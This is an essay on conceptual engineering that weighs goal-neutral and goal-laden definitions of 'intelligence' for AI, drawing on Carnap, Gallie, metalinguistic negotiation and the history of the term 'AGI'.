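*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies Carnap's four requirements to definitions of intelligence. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should also be exact and simple, and it should be fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state many general laws. If we defined intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, the definition would be exact and simple, but it would have almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word. The similarity need not be close, though. The everyday concept of a fish once covered whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower one that was more useful to them.

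*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) uses similarly scientific criteria. People should be able to test a definition by observing what a system produces, and the definition should separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones and apply in the same way to humans, machines and nature. The resulting definition is, roughly, the ability to produce new examples of a concept after seeing some. For example, someone who has read a few sonnets and can write another has this ability. None of the criteria concerns the effect of the word "intelligent" on people who hear it.

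Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, start from the reasons for having a concept and argue that its best version depends on the context. Their main example is fairness. Simulations suggest that a bank's loan algorithm can harm poorer groups if it approves the same share of applicants from every group, because some people then receive loans they can't repay. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore favour a measure that compares how often the algorithm makes this mistake in each group. In medicine, a missed illness may be the worse mistake, so a hospital might need a different measure of fairness.

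Four standards seem to matter most in choosing a sense of "intelligence". It should help people predict and measure what systems do, fit ordinary usage well enough that listeners don't misunderstand it, and lead people to make better decisions. It should also be neutral on open moral questions, so that nobody can win an argument about which goals are good, or whether there are moral facts, just by defining a word. Carnap's requirements cover only the first two standards, because he was mainly interested in concepts for science.

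### The case for the goal-neutral sense

Skill at reaching goals is what makes a system powerful. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine could break into a bank's computers needs to know how well it plans, and a concept of intelligence that mixed planning with good judgement would hide that. Suppose an intelligence scale averaged a machine's scores for skill and judgement, each out of 100. A machine with 100 for skill and 20 for judgement would score 60, and so would a machine with 60 for each, though the first is probably far more dangerous.

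People can also measure skill without settling ethical questions. Two observers with opposite moral views can agree that a program won 90 of 100 chess games. They would find it much harder to agree on how often it chose a worthwhile goal.

The goal-neutral sense also leaves room to say that a capable system has bad goals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar choice by adopting a non-moralised definition of "AI assistant", one that does not refer to moral facts or properties. Such a definition might require only that an assistant perform administrative tasks for its user, whereas a moralised definition might require it to promote the user's well-being. The paper chooses a non-moralised definition partly because research on how assistants ought to behave is still young and partly because reasonable people disagree about which goals an assistant may pursue. Both reasons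 apply to "intelligence" too, since reasonable people disagree at least as much about which final goals are good.

*Unsocial Intelligence* is sympathetic to a broader sense of the word, but one of its footnotes supports the narrower one. The footnote calls it bad practice to settle open empirical questions by definition, such as whether a machine needs human-like processes to achieve human-like results. Whether very capable machines will give up terrible goals is also largely an empirical question, and the strongest goal-laden sense settles it by definition. The goal-neutral sense leaves it open, because someone who defines intelligence as skill could still discover that every highly skilled machine is wise.

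This case supports having the concept but gives no reason to call it "intelligence". "Capability", or Armstrong's "efficiency", would be just as useful for predicting what a machine can do, and would sound less like a compliment. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) complain that AI developers define "intelligence" to suit their benchmarks or products while benefiting from the word's positive connotations.

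A could answer that the goal-neutral sense is also close to ordinary usage. When people say that one person is more intelligent than another, they are rarely comparing the worth of the two people's goals. Chen wants the word to mean the same thing whether we compare people or machines, and by that standard A has a small advantage. It is only small because people also call aims stupid, as B does.

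### The case for the goal-laden sense

B's best argument begins with the praise and trust that the word carries. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, treats intelligence as a thick concept, like health and well-being, so calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it. On this view, defining or measuring intelligence requires deciding which abilities are worth having, so its definition is not purely technical.

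Several definitions of AGI reflect value judgments. OpenAI's charter puts economic value first, and the influential "Levels of AGI" framework leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although some are easy to describe, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposed test of going into an ordinary American home and making coffee. Such choices influence what developers build, even though they can look technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the trap of treating them as purely technical "Presuming Value-Neutrality", and give Legg and Hutter's measure as an example. The criticism is partly fair, since somebody has to choose the measure's weights.

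A narrow definition of intelligence could have a similar influence, if researchers who count only skill build machines that cannot question their designers' goals.

*Unsocial Intelligence* also borrows an argument about "inductive risk" from the philosophy of science. Scientists should demand more evidence for a claim when wrongly accepting it could do great harm. The paper extends this to definitions, arguing that a definition of AGI could affect almost everyone, so social values should influence which one people adopt, and those affected should have a say, perhaps through citizens' assemblies.

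The paper ends with an older idea of intelligence from John Dewey and other philosophers of democracy. Villagers who share a forest may disagree about what they want from it as well as how to get it. An intelligent solution cannot be only the best means to a fixed goal, because the villagers first have to work out what the goal should be. This is probably the best example of an everyday use of "intelligence" that includes choosing goals, though it describes a group's deliberation rather than a single mind.

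A can accept nearly all of this. A definition can depend on its authors' values without requiring the machine to have good values. Doctors have to decide which conditions are bad for people before they can define "health", but a healthy person can still be wicked. People may likewise need values to decide which abilities count as intelligence, and still count only abilities that are useful for any goal. The argument shows that Bostrom made a choice when he defined intelligence, but he said so himself and gave his reasons.

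The point about trust can also work against B. If "intelligent" implied good judgement about goals, the label would give people a stronger reason to trust a machine, and companies would have more to gain from using it. Somebody would have to decide which goals are good and check the machine's goals before allowing the label. The weaker goal-laden sense, which requires only that a machine revise its goals after reflection, avoids part of this problem but does not guarantee good goals.

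B might instead adapt an idea from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which defines assistants by what their designers intend them to do. An assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. Similarly, B could define an intelligent machine as one that is *supposed* to judge goals well. B could then call the paperclip maximizer an intelligent machine that had gone wrong. But the definition would not cover a machine whose designers wanted only paperclips, since it would be doing what they intended.

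### Concepts that people never stop disputing

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested", meaning that their users will never stop disputing their proper use. Hansen's *Metalinguistic Proposals* lists Gallie's seven conditions. The concept must express a value judgement, be internally complex, allow different descriptions, and remain open to revision. Its users must know that others contest their use, and defend that use against rivals. They must also trace the concept to a shared original example, and their competition must help preserve or develop what was good in that example.

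*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies Gallie's idea to "intelligence" and "AGI". Both terms meet several of the conditions, but the paper leaves open whether the people who use them share an original example. The human mind is an obvious candidate, since most definitions of AGI compare machines with people. A and B could both start from it, with A emphasizing how well humans plan and B emphasizing that they sometimes reconsider what they want.

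If the idea fits even partly, more evidence about what AI systems can do will not be enough to end the argument. Aguilera Briones gives the example of a research team that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4 in 2023. Other researchers largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

Aguilera Briones blames the continuing argument over "intelligence" on the word's evaluative core, which is less convincing. Hansen cites Pekka Väyrynen's argument that a concept can be essentially contestable whether or not it is evaluative. Scholars argued for a long time about the meaning of "probability", which is not a term of praise. People may keep arguing about "intelligence" because they need the word for different purposes. If so, giving each purpose its own concept would help.

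Aguilera Briones proposes a way to compare definitions of AGI that doesn't require everyone to agree on one. It aims to identify which definitions could support a public decision about whether a system qualifies. One of the five criteria is that a definition must say clearly whether AGI has to set its own goals, though either answer is acceptable. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who decides when a system meets it, and who may change it.

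Aguilera Briones tried this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. This is a demonstration, not a proper test, because one person chose and scored all the definitions, and the evidence about AI systems came from 2024 and 2025.

### Separate words, numbered senses and other compromises

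Using separate words, such as "capability" and "wisdom", would end the competition over "intelligence", but whoever gave up the word would also lose the prestige it carries.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a similar problem with the label "AI safety". Many researchers use it mainly for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause, which leaves work on bias and privacy at the margins. The boundaries of the field affect which research people take seriously and which experts get to speak in political debates. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore favour a broad concept that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI.

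By the same reasoning, people who study machines' judgement about goals might lose attention, and perhaps money, if "intelligence" meant only skill. But the comparison with "AI safety" is limited, because that term names a field, and a broad name encourages people to judge every project in the field on its merits. A broad definition of "intelligence", which names a property, would combine two abilities that anyone assessing a risk needs to keep apart.

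Numbered senses, like Chalmers's subscripts, would let both sides keep the word. Carnap had earlier numbered two senses of "probability". Probability-1 is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, such as that a particular suspect committed a murder, and probability-2 is how often something happens in the long run, such as a coin landing heads. He thought no broader concept covered both, and that people who didn't say which one they meant would run into difficulties.

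*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen 2026) makes a similar suggestion for "intelligence". Geoffrey Hinton considers today's language models intelligent, while Yann LeCun has said that AI systems are not even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks that such views conflict partly because they concern different aspects of intelligence, and that a separate term for each would make the debate more precise. Nguyen doesn't expect this to end the disagreements.

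New distinctions are easy to invent, so making one requires a reason. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine someone who divides justice into a-justice, for decision procedures whose names begin with the letters *a* to *m*, and b-justice, for the rest. This distinction is useless because the two kinds of justice don't serve different purposes. The distinction between causal and moral responsibility is more helpful. A faulty sensor can cause a self-driving car to crash, but it makes no sense to blame the sensor. A manager who ignored warnings about it may deserve blame without having operated the car.

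Skill and judgement about goals also do different jobs, so the distinction would still be useful if the orthogonality thesis were false and skill always brought good judgement with it. Every creature with a heart also has a kidney, but biologists still need both concepts because the organs do different things. People would also need both concepts to ask whether skill and judgement always go together.

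Authors can also stipulate a meaning for one document. Subasioglu and Subasioglu openly stipulate a definition of intelligence, which they chose because it affects how one would design a system and because people can assess whether a system meets it. They don't claim that it captures what the word has always meant.

Stipulating a definition in a paper does little harm until somebody quotes the paper elsewhere. Chen points out that computer scientists use "complexity" for the time or memory an algorithm needs, and also for the number of layers in a neural network. Both uses have helped research, though Chen thinks using one word for two concepts causes needless misunderstandings. "Intelligence" is riskier because people outside the field read about it too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "Illusion of Consensus" about AGI, in which a familiar term makes people think they share a goal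 when they don't.

The most flexible compromise is to let the meaning vary with the purpose. Plunkett and Sundell find it plausible that "fish" should mean one thing in science and another on a restaurant menu. Aguilera Briones explains why the same may be true of AGI. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness, while forecasters need a definition tied to trends they can measure. A definition that triggers safety precautions should err toward including too much, but one that decides ownership under a contract has to avoid including either too much or too little. *Unsocial Intelligence* likewise doubts that the best terms for measuring progress are also the best for assessing risk.

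The purpose has to be quite specific. "For regulation" would be too vague, since the safer sense can depend on what a particular rule does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and want researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal, pursue several specific goals instead, and say which ones they mean.

The goal-neutral sense serves better for stating the orthogonality thesis and estimating risk. It is easier to measure, and it leaves open how a very capable machine would behave. The best arguments for the goal-laden sense show that people also need a concept of good judgement about goals, but that concept would be clearer under its own name. The case for the goal-neutral sense is weaker in advertising and news reports, where readers may take "intelligent" as a reason to trust a machine. Writers there would do better to say what the machine can do and what it is trying to achieve.

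### Who can change what a word means

Any of these arrangements would require people to change how they talk. Hansen defines a metalinguistic proposal as a speech act meant to give an audience a reason to use or understand a word in a particular way. Making such a proposal is much easier than getting people to follow it.

In the early 1980s, for example, an expert from the RAND Corporation recommended saying "keyboarding" instead of "typing". Typing sounded like low-status secretarial work, and the expert hoped managers would be more willing to learn keyboarding. In the 2015–2017 part of a large collection of American English texts, "typing" appears 2,136 times and "keyboarding" 7 times.

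Proposals work better between two people. In experiments by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, two participants sat on opposite sides of a barrier with matching sets of picture cards, and one described the cards so that the other could put them in the same order. Pairs who had settled on "the pennyloafer" for one of the shoes usually kept that name, but participants who got a new partner were less likely to keep it. Some people resisted even in this setting. In one pair, one person kept saying "red dog" and the other "red lab" until the last of eight rounds, although each knew which picture the other meant.

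A stipulated definition in a paper resembles these small agreements. Bostrom's readers have to understand his use of "intelligence" while they read, but they need not adopt it. A statutory definition relies on authority instead. Hansen contrasts ordinary speakers, who can only propose a usage, with a journal editor, who can require one. He also contrasts them with the Academy of the Hebrew Language, whose decisions bind government agencies in Israel. A legislature can tell courts what "superintelligence" means in a particular act, but it can't make newspapers or companies use the word that way in general. Even official language academies don't automatically override the competing standards that other speakers follow.

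Changing public usage is especially hard when the other side is also trying to change it. The trade association of the American firearms industry wants people to reserve "assault rifle" for fully automatic weapons, although it knows that supporters of gun control use the term more broadly. Hansen thinks such a proposal is defective when a speaker addresses it to people who will certainly reject it, because one cannot intend what one believes to be impossible. But it may still persuade people who haven't made up their minds. B's remark about stupid goals might likewise persuade someone else who is listening, even if it doesn't persuade A.

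Plunkett and Sundell discuss philosophers' disagreement about how much anyone can change a public language on purpose. Sigurd Jorem is pessimistic about changing the standing meanings of words but thinks smaller changes are feasible. Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber think institutions can bring about large changes, as the World Health Organization does when it classifies diseases, though they doubt that this is desirable. Allison Koslow emphasizes that many small changes can add up. Plunkett and Sundell have not yet worked out how metalinguistic negotiation could contribute to large changes, but they suspect it could, since people who argue on the radio can reach a big audience.

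The history of "AGI" shows that a small group can popularize a term without controlling what it comes to mean. In 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about AI with broad abilities. Goertzel emailed colleagues for suggestions, and Shane Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". (Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997.) By Goertzel's account, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence*, the term began to spread through a series of conferences. Goertzel used it for systems that could adapt to new goals and circumstances and apply what they had learned in one context to another. By 2018 OpenAI's charter had given the term its economic definition.
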